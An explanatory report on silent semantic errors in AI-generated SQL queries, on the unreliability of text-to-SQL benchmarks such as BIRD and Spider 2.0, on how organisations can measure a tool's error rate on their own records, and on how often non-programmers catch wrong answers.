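# Reliability of AI-assisted investigations when analysts cannot read the generated queries

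## From a question in plain language to a wrong number

Text-to-SQL means translating a question in ordinary language into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Until recently, an investigator who needed a figure from a database usually asked a specialist to write the query. AI models now do much of that work. Anthropic (2026) reported that its AI model, Claude, handles 95% of the company's business analytics queries. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes a similar tool that OpenAI's engineering, finance and research staff use. Such tools can help anyone whose evidence is in records, such as an auditor counting safety incidents or a compliance officer reviewing access logs.

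Many people who ask an AI model questions about data cannot read the generated query, which is the database instruction or code the model writes from their question. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) counts compliance reviewers and subject experts among those who rely on answers whose queries they could not reconstruct. This matters more because wrong queries usually run and return a believable number instead of an error message.

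A silent error, which computer scientists usually call a "semantic error", is a query that runs without warning but answers a different question from the one the analyst asked. It becomes an undetected error once it has passed every check and someone uses it in a finding. In *NL2SQL-BUGs*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) examined 667 wrong queries that CodeS, an older text-to-SQL model, had written for a standard set of test questions. All but nine were silent errors.

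### Tables, filters and joins

A database keeps information in tables. *Concepts*, a section of the manual for the widely used database program PostgreSQL, defines a table as a named collection of rows that all have the same named columns. In a register of safety incidents, each row would describe one incident, with columns for its number, the system involved and its severity. The schema describes a database's tables and columns and how they connect. A large database does not fit into an AI model's input (*LLMs and SQL*, a course page for Stanford's CS145), so the model works from the schema, whatever notes and example queries the database's owners supply, and sometimes a few sample values.

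A query is an instruction to fetch rows from tables or to calculate something from them. Most queries contain a filter, a condition that decides which rows to include, such as only those from system A. Many also contain a join, which combines rows from two tables by matching values.

An ordinary join, or inner join, can change a count by dropping rows or by repeating them. PostgreSQL's *Joins Between Tables* shows both in one example. It joins a table of three weather records, two for San Francisco and one for Hayward, to a table of cities that lists only San Francisco. Matching on the city's name gives two rows. The Hayward record has no match, so it drops out without any warning. The single San Francisco entry in the cities table appears twice, once beside each of its weather records. A left outer join keeps every row of the first table and puts blanks where the second has no match, but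 the San Francisco entry would still appear twice.

### What the tool does and what the analyst sees

Suppose an investigator types, "How many serious incidents did system A have?" Microsoft's documentation for its Fabric data agent, a tool for asking questions about company data in plain English, describes what happens next. Databricks' *Use a Genie space to explore business data* describes what users of Genie, a competing product, see on the screen.

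The tool first interprets the question. Microsoft's agent rewords it "for clarity and structure" before query-writing starts. If the investigator has not said what "serious" means or which period the question covers, the model decides. OpenAI's agent asks for clarification when instructions are unclear, but uses defaults if no reply comes. Xu and colleagues note that if a question about business growth gives no dates, the agent may assume the last seven or 30 days. The investigator still sees the question as typed, and in Genie has to expand a section to see the interpretation.

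The model then chooses which tables to query. Genie names its source tables beside the answer, which helps, but a table's name seldom shows which rows it leaves out. One OpenAI employee complained of "a lot of tables that are fairly similar", only some of which include logged-out users. It is harder to find out which tables the model passed over and why.

The model then writes the query. Genie hides it behind a "Show code" button, and an investigator who doesn't know SQL learns little from reading it. Even people who know SQL can struggle. Xu and colleagues show a statement of more than 180 lines and concede that it is hard to tell whether the statement joins the right tables. Microsoft's agent validates each query before running it, but only checks the query's form and its compliance with security and content rules. No database program can determine whether the query matches the question.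 According to *TAHOE* (2026), a paper on improving text-to-SQL from past mistakes, that requires either a known right answer or a human check.

When the database runs the query, it returns a result table that doesn't show which rows a filter or join removed. Some errors are still noticeable at this stage. OpenAI's agent looks for a cause and tries again if an intermediate result looks wrong, for instance if it has no rows, but a count of 3 gives no such sign of error when the correct count is 4.

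Last, the model writes the answer for the investigator in a sentence or two, perhaps with a chart. This is the part most people read, and it can differ from the query that ran. Dutta and Moharir warn that an explanation may describe an exclusion, such as leaving out trial accounts, that was not in the query.

### Six incidents on file

The investigator's database has two tables. The first lists six incidents. The second lists five follow-up actions, one per row, each with the number of the incident it belongs to. The last column shown here counts the actions for each incident.

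| Incident | System | Severity | Follow-up actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | high | 3 |
| 2 | A | high | 1 |
| 3 | A | critical | 1 |
| 4 | A | high | 0 |
| 5 | A | low | 0 |
| 6 | B | high | 0 |

If "serious" means high or critical, system A had four serious incidents, numbers 1 to 4. Number 5 is low and number 6 belongs to system B. A correct query needs only the first table:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*)
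FROM incidents
WHERE system = 'A'
  AND severity IN ('high', 'critical');
```

The first line counts rows, the second names the table, and the last two are the filter. The answer is 4.

Now suppose the model also brings in the actions table. It might do so because an earlier question in the same chat concerned follow-up, since Genie, for one, uses earlier messages to inform later answers. It might also do so for no visible reason: Liu and colleagues list unneeded tables as a particularly frequent fault. The query then reads:

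```sql
SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM incidents
JOIN actions ON actions.incident_id = incidents.incident_id
WHERE incidents.system = 'A'
  AND incidents.severity IN ('high', 'critical');
```

The join pairs each incident with each of its actions. Incident 1 has three actions and fills three rows, incidents 2 and 3 fill one row each, and incident 4 has no action and disappears. The query counts rows, so the answer is 5. Someone who suspects double counting can have the tool count distinct incidents instead. The repeats go away and the answer becomes 3, because that repair does nothing for incident 4. (A left outer join would have kept incident 4. It produces six rows, and counting distinct incidents among them gives the correct 4.)

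The other fault can occur without a join. If the model translates "serious" into a filter for only the severity "high", the query counts incidents 1, 2 and 4, omits the critical one, and also returns a total of 3. If the query combines this filter with the join and counts distinct incidents, it counts only incidents 1 and 2.

| What the generated query does | What it counts | Answer |
|---|---|---|
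| Filters on high or critical, no join | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 |
| Joins to actions, counts rows | 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 | 5 |
| Joins to actions, counts distinct incidents | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| Filters on high alone, no join | 1, 2, 4 | 3 |
| Joins to actions, filters on high alone, counts distinct incidents | 1, 2 | 2 |
| Joins to actions, filters on high alone, counts rows | 1, 1, 1, 2 | 4 |

None of these answers would look odd to someone who did not already know the right one. The join drops the incident nobody followed up, which is probably the one an oversight body most needs to hear about. When a query counts distinct incidents after this join, each incident that a company neglects lowers the total, so the company's record looks better the fewer incidents it follows up. *Bridging Global Intent with Local Details* (2025), a paper on detecting silent errors, examines a model-written query with the same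 flaw, an inner join that would leave out every school without test scores.

Because both faults give a total of 3, an investigator who puts the question to two tools might take their agreement as confirmation, even though one has missed incident 4 and the other incident 3. The investigator would have to compare the incident numbers, not just the totals, to see this. The filter error is easier to spot than the join error. Genie displays the filters it has applied, so a careful reader with no knowledge of SQL could notice "high" without "critical". The join would probably show up only as a second table name.

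The query in the last row of the table is wrong, although it returns the right answer. It gets 4 by adding three rows for incident 1 and one for incident 2, so if one more action were recorded for incident 2, it would return 5. Liu and colleagues count such queries as errors because a result that is right for the current data may be wrong when the data change. Dutta and Moharir tried to measure how often this happens by testing a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, on 100 questions from BIRD, a benchmark built on realistic databases. With a plain prompt, the model got 20 answers right, but 11 of them failed a check of the underlying computation. The sample of 20 is small, and because the check compares each query with a reference query, it may have rejected some valid queries that took a different approach.

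### Other common silent errors

The most common fault varies with the tool and the database. *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (2026) attributed an estimated 60–70% of 174 silent errors to totals or groupings at the wrong level. In *UniQL* (2026), faulty filters and wrong table or column references were the most common causes of failure in most versions of SQL. The mechanisms are old, and people who write SQL by hand make the same mistakes.

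**Missing values.** An empty cell, which SQL calls NULL, stands for an unknown value. According to PostgreSQL's manual, comparing anything with NULL yields unknown rather than true or false. A filter keeps only the rows for which its condition is true. Suppose a seventh incident at system A has no severity rating yet. A filter for "severity is not low" drops it, although nobody has rated it low. The PostgreSQL wiki's *Don't Do This*, a list of common mistakes, describes a worse case. A query can look for incidents without follow-up by selecting those whose number is NOT IN the list of incident numbers in the actions table. If even one action has an empty incident number, the query returns no rows, and the investigator concludes that every incident was followed up.

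**Date boundaries.** SQL's BETWEEN includes both ends of a range, but if a column records the time as well as the date, an end date given without a time means midnight at the start of that day. A query for incidents between 1 and 31 March therefore misses nearly everything that happened on 31 March. Time zones also shift the boundary, since 11.30 p.m. on 31 March in San Francisco is already 1 April in UTC, the international reference time. A phrase such as "last quarter" is ambiguous too, because an organisation's financial year may not match the calendar year.

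**Wrong denominators.** Three of system A's four serious incidents have at least one follow-up action, a rate of 75%. If the query calculates the rate after the join, incident 4 drops out of the denominator and the rate becomes three out of three, or 100%. A query can also omit the division. In an example from Dutta and Moharir, a user asks for average revenue per customer and the tool returns total revenue, which may put the region with the most customers first. Similarly, if a user asks for incidents per thousand hours of use, the tool could return total incidents and single out the system people use most.

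**Truncated results.** Microsoft's agent returns at most 25 rows and 25 columns in a reply, and the company warns that it may base answers to follow-up questions on the truncated result. An investigator who asks for this year's incidents and then asks how many were serious may get a count based on only the first 25. Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Agentic Data Systems*, calculates the uncertainty this creates. In his example, a query finds 343 accounts but returns only the first 100. If 12 of those meet a further condition, the true number could be anything from 12 to 255, because any of the 243 missing accounts might meet it too. Ties cause a smaller version of the problem, since a query for the system with the most incidents that keeps only the top row will return only one system even when two share first place.

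A query can go wrong by excluding individual records when it should exclude every user or system that has such a record. The Stanford page uses the example of finding users who do not listen to Taylor Swift. A query that removes her songs and lists the remaining users returns four people, three of whom listen to her as well as other music. A query that removes everyone who has ever played one of her songs returns only one user. In the incident register, neither system was free of serious incidents, but a query that removes those incidents and lists the remaining systems returns system A because it also had one low-severity incident.

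**Values that do not exist.** A model that has not seen the values in a column may guess how they are written. *Bridging Global Intent with Local Details* gives an example in which a question about Fresno County leads to a filter on the city "Fres". Such a filter matches nothing, so a count returns zero, which an analyst can mistake for a finding.

### Automation bias

These errors end up in a finding only if the person who receives the number accepts it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what it fails to flag. Psychologists call it an error of commission when a person follows wrong advice, as when the tool reports three serious incidents and the investigator writes down three, although a memo in the case file describes a fourth. It is an error of omission when a person overlooks a problem because the tool gave no warning, as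 when the tool drops rows without saying so and the investigator doesn't ask about them. A silent error can lead to both, since it supplies a wrong number and no warning. The way the number is presented probably matters too. Peng and Zhao (2026), in *Self-service data analytics in Slack*, write that someone who gets a single figure in a chat message has none of the trend lines and related measures that a dashboard would show, and is likely to accept a confidently wrong answer about data they rarely look at. This is the judgement of two people who help run such a tool at Anthropic, and experiments have tested the matter more strictly. Anthropic lists its safeguards against wrong answers and says that none of them fully catches a wrong answer that looks plausible and that people use "without objection".

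## Finding out how often a tool's queries are wrong

An analyst who cannot recognise a wrong answer needs to know how often the tool gives one. Vendors usually quote a score on a public benchmark, a fixed set of questions with reference answers. These scores show that the technology has improved quickly, but they are poor predictors of how accurate a tool will be on a particular organisation's records. Many of the benchmarks' reference answers are also wrong.

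### Benchmark scores

Most benchmarks measure execution accuracy. People write a reference query for each question, and a scoring program runs it and the tool's query on the same database. The tool's query counts as correct if both return the same result.

Two of the most widely used benchmarks are BIRD and Spider 2.0. BIRD has 12,751 pairs of questions and queries over 95 databases. Its home page, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, reports that data engineers and database students scored 92.96%. In June 2026, Google's Gemini-SQL2 ranked first among AI systems with 80.04%. According to The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-xhigh scored about 72.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 about 70.9%. Three years earlier, GPT-4 scored 54.89%.

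The Spider 2.0 benchmark uses company databases that often have more than 1,000 columns, and a correct query can run to over 100 lines. In 2024 OpenAI's o1-preview solved 17.1% of the benchmark's tasks. By May 2026 the top two entries on one version, Spider 2.0-Snow, had scored 90.31% and 86.28%, according to the leaderboard on XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0*. XLANG Lab has published the answers so that developers can test their systems, which also makes it easier to tune a system to the benchmark. Both scores predate the strongest models available in December 2026, which probably do better.

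A leaderboard score measures a whole system, including the parts built around the AI model. Three systems on XLANG Lab's leaderboard use Claude Sonnet 4, and they scored 61.43%, 38.39% and 25.78%. Google Cloud says it entered a BIRD track that admits only single models because additions such as preparing the schema in advance or retrieving similar examples can raise accuracy. An organisation should therefore not expect its tool to match the accuracy of a leaderboard entry just because both use the same model.

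How often a tool's queries are wrong also depends on the kind of question. Many BIRD questions come with a hint, such as that a condition on a loan means the account type must be "OWNER". In May 2024, an IBM system scored 67.86% with such hints and 57.13% without them. An investigator who asks about "serious" incidents can rarely supply a hint. *BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, 2026) reports that GPT-5 completed at most 17% of the tasks in a variant of BIRD that requires a model to interact over several turns.

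### Wrong queries that pass and right ones that fail

Execution accuracy compares results, so a wrong query passes if it happens to return the right ones. The double-faulted query in the incident register, which returned 4 by counting one incident three times, would be marked correct. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found a similar case in BIRD, in a question that asks which driver had the slowest third lap in the French Grand Prix. The database stores lap times as text, so a query that sorts them as stored puts an 11-minute lap before a two-minute lap, because "1" comes before "2". No lap in the data was long enough to expose the fault, so Jin and Zhu added an invented driver with a lap of 11:00.365 to make a faulty query return a different answer from a sound one. They made such additions for six of the 100 BIRD questions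 they corrected.

A wrong query also passes if it repeats a mistake in the reference query. On two of those questions, the reference query and a text-to-SQL model's query both wrongly counted duplicates, so the benchmark marked the model's query correct.

Scoring programs can also mark correct answers wrong. Microsoft's *SQL query generation from natural language* (2026) describes a test in which engineers asked an AI agent what percentage of returned goods had a warranty claim. The agent correctly answered 53.30%, but the scoring program marked this wrong because the agent had also supplied the two totals behind the percentage. For seven of the Spider 2.0-Snow questions that Jin and Zhu examined, an answer passes only if the query strips out quotation marks, a step the questions don't mention.

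In *Understanding, Detecting, and Repairing Real-World In-Context-Learning-Based Text-to-SQL Errors*, Shen, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined 12,340 queries that older GPT models had written for BIRD and its simpler predecessor, Spider. They concluded that the benchmarks' grading was unreliable for 1,905 of the queries, or 15%. Wrong reference queries caused just over half of these cases.

### An audit of the reference answers

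Jin and Zhu checked the reference answers to the 498 distinct questions in BIRD Mini-Dev, a selection from BIRD's public development set, and to the 121 questions in Spider 2.0-Snow whose reference queries were public in August 2025.

The audit had three stages. First, an AI reviewer named SAR-Agent, which used OpenAI's o3 model, examined every question. It received the question, any hint, the reference query and a description of the tables. In each of up to 30 rounds, it wrote and ran a small query to test one aspect of the reference query, then used the result to choose the next test. It then reported whether the question was ambiguous and whether the reference query was correct, with its reasons. Next, two members of the research team independently checked every question the agent flagged, and the whole team of four settled disagreements. Finally, the team searched the same databases for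 more cases of the faults it had found and, for BIRD, added errors from an earlier audit by the company Arcwise.

They found errors in 263 of the 498 BIRD questions (52.8%) and 76 of the 121 from Spider 2.0-Snow (62.8%). These rates count every kind of fault, including ambiguous questions and wrong hints, so they overstate how many reference queries are wrong. In a second exercise, the team corrected a random sample of 100 questions from BIRD's full development set. They changed 48 in some way and rewrote the reference query for 41, which is a better estimate of how many reference queries are wrong.

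The team judged the output of its own tool, which might have biased the count upwards. Arcwise's experts, working without the tool, had already reported errors in 161 of the 498 questions, or about a third. The count probably also misses some errors, because nobody fully reviewed the questions that the agent passed. The Spider 2.0 team revised its reference queries in October 2025, so the 62.8% doesn't describe the answers behind the score of 90.31%.

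Jin and Zhu then ran 16 text-to-SQL systems on the 100 sampled questions before and after correction. Twelve scored higher afterwards and four scored lower. One system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first. For 12 of the questions CHESS newly got right, the team had corrected only the reference query, and in 11 of those CHESS's original query already matched the corrected one. Another system, SFT CodeS-15B, fell from 56% to 52%. Systems moved five places in the ranking on average and nine at most. For the average system, about 16 answers changed from wrong to right and eight from right to wrong. Some of these changes come from clearer wording, because the team also rewrote 19 of the questions.

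The ranking before correction hardly predicted the ranking after it. The correlation was 0.32, where 1 means identical order, and with only 16 systems this is not clearly different from zero. The ranks are also fragile because one question in a sample of 100 changes a score by a full percentage point. The changes in individual scores are firmer evidence than the changes in rank.

A system that scores 80% on BIRD may therefore get more or less than a fifth of its answers wrong. The benchmark marked down most of the 16 systems unfairly. But the two that had led the ranking each lost 14 points they had previously earned, more than any other system, and fell to seventh and 11th place. Their developers may have tuned them to the benchmark's wrong answers, although the audit did not test this. BIRD keeps its final test set hidden, so outsiders can't check whether the answers in it are any better.

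### Silent errors in queries written by people

The audit is also evidence of human error, because people wrote these reference queries and other people reviewed them. BIRD used double-blind annotation followed by an expert review, and in September 2023 its organisers announced that they had checked every case in the development set and fixed all the errors they found. The Spider 2.0 team corrected 45% of its examples in a first round of validation and 5% in a second, yet the audit still found faults in well over half of the examples it covered.

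AI models make many of the same mistakes. Four Spider 2.0-Snow queries end their date range at midnight at the start of the last day, so they miss that day's records. Another four count rows that a join has duplicated. One swaps latitude and longitude. Several BIRD queries calculate a patient's age by subtracting the birth year from the current year, which gives an age one year too high for anyone whose birthday is still to come. In both benchmarks the most common fault, present in 58% of the faulty examples, was a misunderstanding of the data or the schema.

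An investigator who gives the question to a specialist instead of an AI model therefore still needs a check on the answer. BIRD's annotators covered more than 37 subject areas, from hockey to healthcare. An analyst who has worked with one incident register for years may well make fewer mistakes than they did, but the audit did not measure this.

On BIRD, people confirmed errors in 228 of the 274 questions flagged by SAR-Agent, the AI reviewer, so 17% of its warnings were false. It found 138 of Arcwise's 161 errors and missed at least 35 of the 263 errors in the final count. A review cost $0.44 per question on BIRD and $1.11 on Spider 2.0-Snow. The agent can't replace a human reviewer, but it is cheap enough for an organisation to run on every reference answer it writes.

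### How many wrong queries give a warning

People who write about AI and data often state that 97% of wrong AI-generated queries run without a warning. One example is Adrienne Vermorel's *Silent SQL Errors in AI-Generated Code*, a web note for data engineers that names neither the model nor the benchmark. The figure comes from a pilot experiment mentioned in *ErrorLLM* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), where only 3% of the wrong queries raised a warning when they ran. The paper's main experiment had a similar result. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, got about 677 of 1,534 BIRD questions wrong, and running the queries exposed about 20 of these (2.95%).

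That figure comes from one older model on one benchmark, and some of the 677 were probably right, because BIRD's reference answers are unreliable. Other researchers' results provide a check on the figure. Shen and colleagues removed cases where the benchmark was at fault. *BiomedSQL* (2025) used different questions, about biomedical research. The calculation in the last column treats every query that the database refused to run as a visible failure.

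| Source | Model | Wrong | Failed visibly | Ran without warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, BIRD | GPT-3.5 | 786 | 96 | 88% |
| Shen and colleagues, BIRD | GPT-4o | 448 | 17 | 96% |
| Hong and colleagues, BIRD | GPT-4o | about 677 | about 20 | 97% |
| *BiomedSQL* | GPT-4o | 251 | 7 | 97% |
| *BiomedSQL* | o3-mini | 229 | 1 | over 99% |
| *BiomedSQL* | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 298 | 9 | 97% |
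| *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* | GPT-4o-mini | 187 | 13 | 93% |

(The rows for Shen and colleagues count errors, and one query can contain several.)

The 97% figure holds up well for models from 2024 and 2025 that could see the schema, but the result is very different without it. In the *SAL* experiment, GPT-4o-mini first had to guess table and column names, and 97.6% of its queries failed visibly. That 97.6% measures nearly the opposite of the 97% figure. Once the model had the schema, visible failures fell to 2.6% of all queries and correct answers rose from about 2% to 62.6%. Most of the remaining errors were silent. Improvements of this kind remove the most noticeable errors, so an analyst who judges a tool by how rarely it shows an error message will overrate it.

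Newer models seem to continue the trend. *TSSDA* (2026), a November paper on databases of time-stamped measurements, compares the mistakes of several systems on 300 questions. Invalid queries made up a smaller share of GPT-6.1-sol's errors than of any other system's, while errors in using the schema and in arranging the output each made up a larger share.

### Which faults are common

Shen and colleagues produced the largest classification of faults, spending about 840 hours sorting 4,602 wrong queries into 27 types. More than a third of the errors fitted no type because the query needed a complete rewrite. Among those they could classify in GPT-4o's BIRD queries, the most common error was returning the wrong thing, such as by naming the wrong column or dividing by the wrong total, which accounted for 84 of 448 errors. Wrong filter conditions came next with 42, and 26 were searches for a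 value that the column cannot contain.

Moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o within the same system reduced some types of error far more than others. Cases of choosing the wrong table fell from 87 to 10, but wrong outputs fell only from 115 to 84. Errors of one type rose from 15 to 22. In these, the query looks up a list of values, such as the two card sets that contain a certain card, and then compares records with the list using an equals sign. The database program SQLite takes the first value and ignores the second without warning. It also gives no warning when it divides one whole number by another and discards the fraction, so that 1.416 becomes 1.

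The mix of errors depends on the subject. In *BiomedSQL*, 131 of GPT-4o's 251 errors involved a wrong table or join, and another 97 involved a missing or wrong cut-off, such as the level at which a result counts as statistically significant. "Serious" in an incident register is a similar cut-off. Mahmud and Kandogan, of the research company Megagon Labs, found 153 recurring failures in queries that ran successfully for 236 questions about finance, human resources and public safety.

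Investigators who work with system logs face other kinds of error. In an example from *TQTS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for time-series databases, the query should have subtracted the value an hour ago from the current value. The model instead used a built-in function that estimates the change by extrapolation. It also chose the wrong measure, and the two errors together produced incorrect values and rankings. In an example from *TSSDA*, a query for three series of prices returned the wrong ones because it skipped the first three.

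Even an analyst who knows SQL would miss some of these faults. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (2026), which tested Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, describes failures in choosing between similar tables, applying an organisation's own formulas and deciding which date to count from. The queries were valid SQL, and a reader would have needed to know the organisation's definitions as well as SQL to tell them from correct ones.

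Adrienne Vermorel's *AI-Generated SQL Failure Modes* reports, at second hand, a much-repeated example of a date fault from Thomson Reuters Labs. The lab's AI agent reportedly overstated a conversion rate by about 40% because it limited one table to a certain period but not the table joined to it. Vermorel also reports that an audit found inconsistent date filters in 73% of time-based analyses, but does not say how many analyses it covered or how it defined an inconsistency, so the 73% can't be used to estimate a tool's error rate. The fault is easy to reproduce. If a query divides all the incidents on file by the hours of use in March alone, the incident rate will be far too high.

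### Two tests inside companies

Tests on data like a company's own give a better idea of what an investigator will encounter. Microsoft engineers tried several tools on databases with obscure column names and little documentation. Their own agents got about 75% of the answers right. Most of the failures were queries that ran but returned a wrong result. One query added only five of the eight fields that made up a cost, so its total was 46% too low.

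Databricks' Genie scored 9.5% in the same tests with no documentation, 69.23% after the engineers added descriptions and instructions, and 88.5% after three rounds in which they stored corrected queries for it to reuse. A vendor could truthfully quote a buyer any of these figures. The percentages suggest that the test set had only about 26 questions. If so, the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 80.77% and GPT-5 Mini at 69.23% is three questions, too few to show that one model is better.

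In *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents*, Kolli, Chen and colleagues (2026) checked the steps behind an agent's answers as well as the answers themselves. They asked an online marketplace's internal agent 50 business questions, running each three times with a faster model and three times with a more capable one, and recorded every table lookup and query. When asked to compare first-quarter revenue with the year before, the more capable model gave figures within about 0.3% of the expert's answer, but it had used the wrong table and skipped the breakdown that would explain the change. Across 30 runs on finance questions, it used a table other than the approved one in 15 and skipped the required breakdown in 27, although every run produced a complete and plausible answer.

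The more capable model changed its tables or its reading of the question between repeated runs on 41 of the 50 questions, and it was fully stable on only one. Kolli and colleagues treat this instability as a minimum because they did only three runs. The study covers one company and two unnamed models, so its rates may not apply elsewhere. It does show that a tool can do well on the final number while using a method that will fail on the next question.

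### Testing a tool on one's own records

An organisation can measure its own error rate with a set of test questions. It needs at least one person who can write queries and knows the records, but only to build the test.

The test questions should be drawn at random from past cases and kept in the investigators' original words. The mix of simple and complex questions can greatly affect the result. In the *SAL* experiment, the tool got 96% of simple questions right, 95% of medium ones and 40.7% of complex ones, so its overall score of 62.6% is far from its accuracy on any of the three groups. Thomson Reuters (2025), writing about legal research tools, recommends matching the test to the real workload in both difficulty and subject. If most questions in an investigation combine several tables, most test questions should too.

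Someone then writes the reference answer to each question without seeing the tool's answer, because a plausible number is hard to ignore after seeing it. The reference should include more than the number. Kolli and colleagues had the expert for each business area also record details such as the required tables, the period, the filters and the claims that must not appear in the answer, and a second analyst reviewed the result. This took a few hours per question, so 100 questions could take several hundred hours, although simple counts should be quicker. Given the audit of BIRD, a second reviewer seems necessary, and an AI reviewer such as SAR-Agent could serve as a third.

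Next, the tester asks the tool each question in a new session, so that earlier questions can't influence the answer, and repeats the whole set at least three times in random order. The test questions must stay out of any store of corrected queries that the tool learns from, because a tool will do better on a question if it has already been given the right query.

The organisation needs to set rules for the comparison in advance. Microsoft allowed small rounding differences and ignored capitalisation, but still had to deal with extra columns. Each answer then falls into one of four groups: right, silently wrong, visibly failed, or declined. The last two are worth keeping separate from the silent errors because they take up time but don't mislead anyone. Where the tool's answer differs from the reference, a person should check both for mistakes. Microsoft's engineers found a few cases in which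 the agent's answer was better than the reference.

The tester also checks queries that return the right answer, comparing their tables, filters and dates with those in the reference query, and counts a right number from a wrong query as an error. If the two queries are written differently and it is unclear whether both are sound, the tester can add a few edge cases to a copy of the database, as Jin and Zhu did with the lap times. In the incident register, these might be an incident without follow-up, one without a severity rating and one on the last evening of the month. The tester then runs both queries on the copy, where a sound query will still return the same result as the reference.

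Suppose that the tool gets 10 of 100 questions wrong. The best estimate of its error rate is 10%, but another 100 questions would have given a somewhat different count. If the true rate is p, the chance of exactly k wrong answers among n questions is

C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of n. Adding up these chances shows which true rates fit the result. With a true rate of 4.9%, the chance of getting 10 or more wrong is only 2.5%. With a true rate of 17.6%, the chance of getting 10 or fewer wrong is also 2.5%. Rates outside these limits fit the result poorly, so the test is compatible with a true rate of roughly 5% to 18%. This is the 95% confidence interval. The same calculation gives the following ranges for other results.

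| Wrong answers in the test | Compatible error rates |
|---|---|
| 0 of 30 | 0% to 12% |
| 3 of 30 | 2% to 27% |
| 0 of 100 | 0% to 4% |
| 10 of 100 | 5% to 18% |
| 30 of 300 | 7% to 14% |

A perfect score on 30 questions is therefore compatible with a true error rate of one in nine. Running the same 100 questions three times doesn't narrow the range, because it adds no new questions. Repeats measure how stable the answers are. To estimate the error rate, the tester should use one run or average the runs for each question. The range accounts only for chance in which questions were selected, not for errors in the reference answers or for a test that is easier than the real work.

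The result applies only to the tested version of the tool on the tested database. The test needs to be repeated when the model changes, even if the new model is more capable. In the study by Kolli and colleagues, 73% of runs ended early with the faster model and none did with the more capable one. But the number of runs with implausible figures rose from 3 to 16 out of 150, partly because the more capable model answered so many more questions.

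Even a low error rate per figure can make it likely that a report contains a mistake. If each figure has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, a report with 20 figures has an 88% chance of containing at least one wrong figure. At 5% the chance is 64%, and at 18% it is 98%. In practice errors tend to cluster, because one misunderstood table can spoil every figure that depends on it. Clustering makes reports with no errors somewhat more likely, but it also makes reports with many errors more likely. The chance of publishing a wrong figure is lower if someone checks the report and corrects errors before it goes out.

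## How often analysts notice a wrong answer

How much a review reduces published errors depends on the reviewer's catch rate, the share of wrong answers the reviewer rejects. The false rejection rate, the share of right answers the reviewer rejects, also matters, because a reviewer could catch every error by rejecting every answer. In the experiment that most closely matches the situation of an analyst who cannot read the query, people caught just under half of the wrong answers and rejected three in ten of the right ones.

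### Thirty answers, 13 of them wrong

In *Understanding the Effect of Algorithm Transparency of Model Explanations*, Rai, Weiland and colleagues (2024) asked 97 undergraduates with no programming background to judge whether 30 answers were correct. A small text-to-SQL model had produced the answers to questions from the Spider benchmark, and 13 of them were wrong. Participants saw the question, the database's tables with a few sample rows, the model's answer and an explanation, but not the query. After each judgement, they immediately saw whether they were right. They had first practised in the same way on ten other questions.

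The explanation came in three versions. One group saw only a confidence score, calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to each piece of the query. A second group also saw which words in the question influenced the model most. The third group read the query as a series of steps in plain English (take all airports, keep the one with the code AKO, return its name), with a score and the influential words for each step.

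| Explanation | People | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | 30 | 68.82% | 49.48% | 17 seconds |
| Score and influential words | 32 | 68.56% | 48.55% | 18 seconds |
| Steps in plain English | 35 | 72.77% | 45.27% | 36 seconds |
| All participants | 97 | 70.16% | 47.66% | 24 seconds |

The group given the fullest explanation took twice as long to read it and had the lowest catch rate. The highest and lowest catch rates differed by only about half a question out of 13, so this is weak evidence that full explanations do harm, but better evidence that they don't help much. All three groups judged about 60% of the answers correctly. Accepting every answer without looking would have scored 57%, so reading added about one correct judgement in 30.

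A short calculation shows what such a reviewer adds. If the tool gets a share e of its answers wrong, and the reviewer has a catch rate c and a false rejection rate f, then the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

e(1 − c) / [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

In the experiment, 43% of all answers were wrong, compared with 36% of the answers people accepted after review. If the same people reviewed answers from a tool with a 10% error rate, and caught wrong answers and rejected right ones at the same rates as before, about 7.7% of the answers they accepted would still be wrong. They would also reject about 32 of every 100 answers, including 27 that were right.

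### Business users with a warning and a bonus

The students had little reason to try hard, but Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, gave their participants several reasons to. They recruited ten marketing and sales professionals who had never worked in programming or data science but used marketing data at least monthly. Each reviewed eight AI-written analyses of weekly sales at a fictional television company. A highlighted note on every task warned that the AI often made mistakes, and the three best reviewers earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 fee. Participants also had to restate the AI's method in their own words before criticising it.

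An AI model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote and ran the code, then described its method and results in plain English. Virk and Liu checked every description against the code and corrected the descriptions where necessary, so the participants had more trustworthy explanations than a real tool guarantees.

The ten marketing professionals did not consistently notice any of the flaws, and all of them missed some that could have led to a bad decision. In one task, the AI had to estimate how much sales would rise at the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tested only $1,000. Five of the ten noticed. In another task, the AI looked for the causes of sudden sales peaks without considering holidays, and most of the participants missed that. In one analysis, the AI recommended a forecasting model, citing an error score of about 134 million without indicating whether that was good or bad. A marketing associate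 wrote, "There doesn't seem to be any obvious deficiencies in this kind of methodology".

The participants found 79 flaws in all, and 72% of these involved technical content, so a lack of training did not stop them from criticising technical work. But often only one person spotted a given flaw. They also noticed faulty statements more readily than omissions. This is a problem for anyone reviewing database answers, where an error can be an omission, such as a join that drops an incident or a filter that leaves out "critical".

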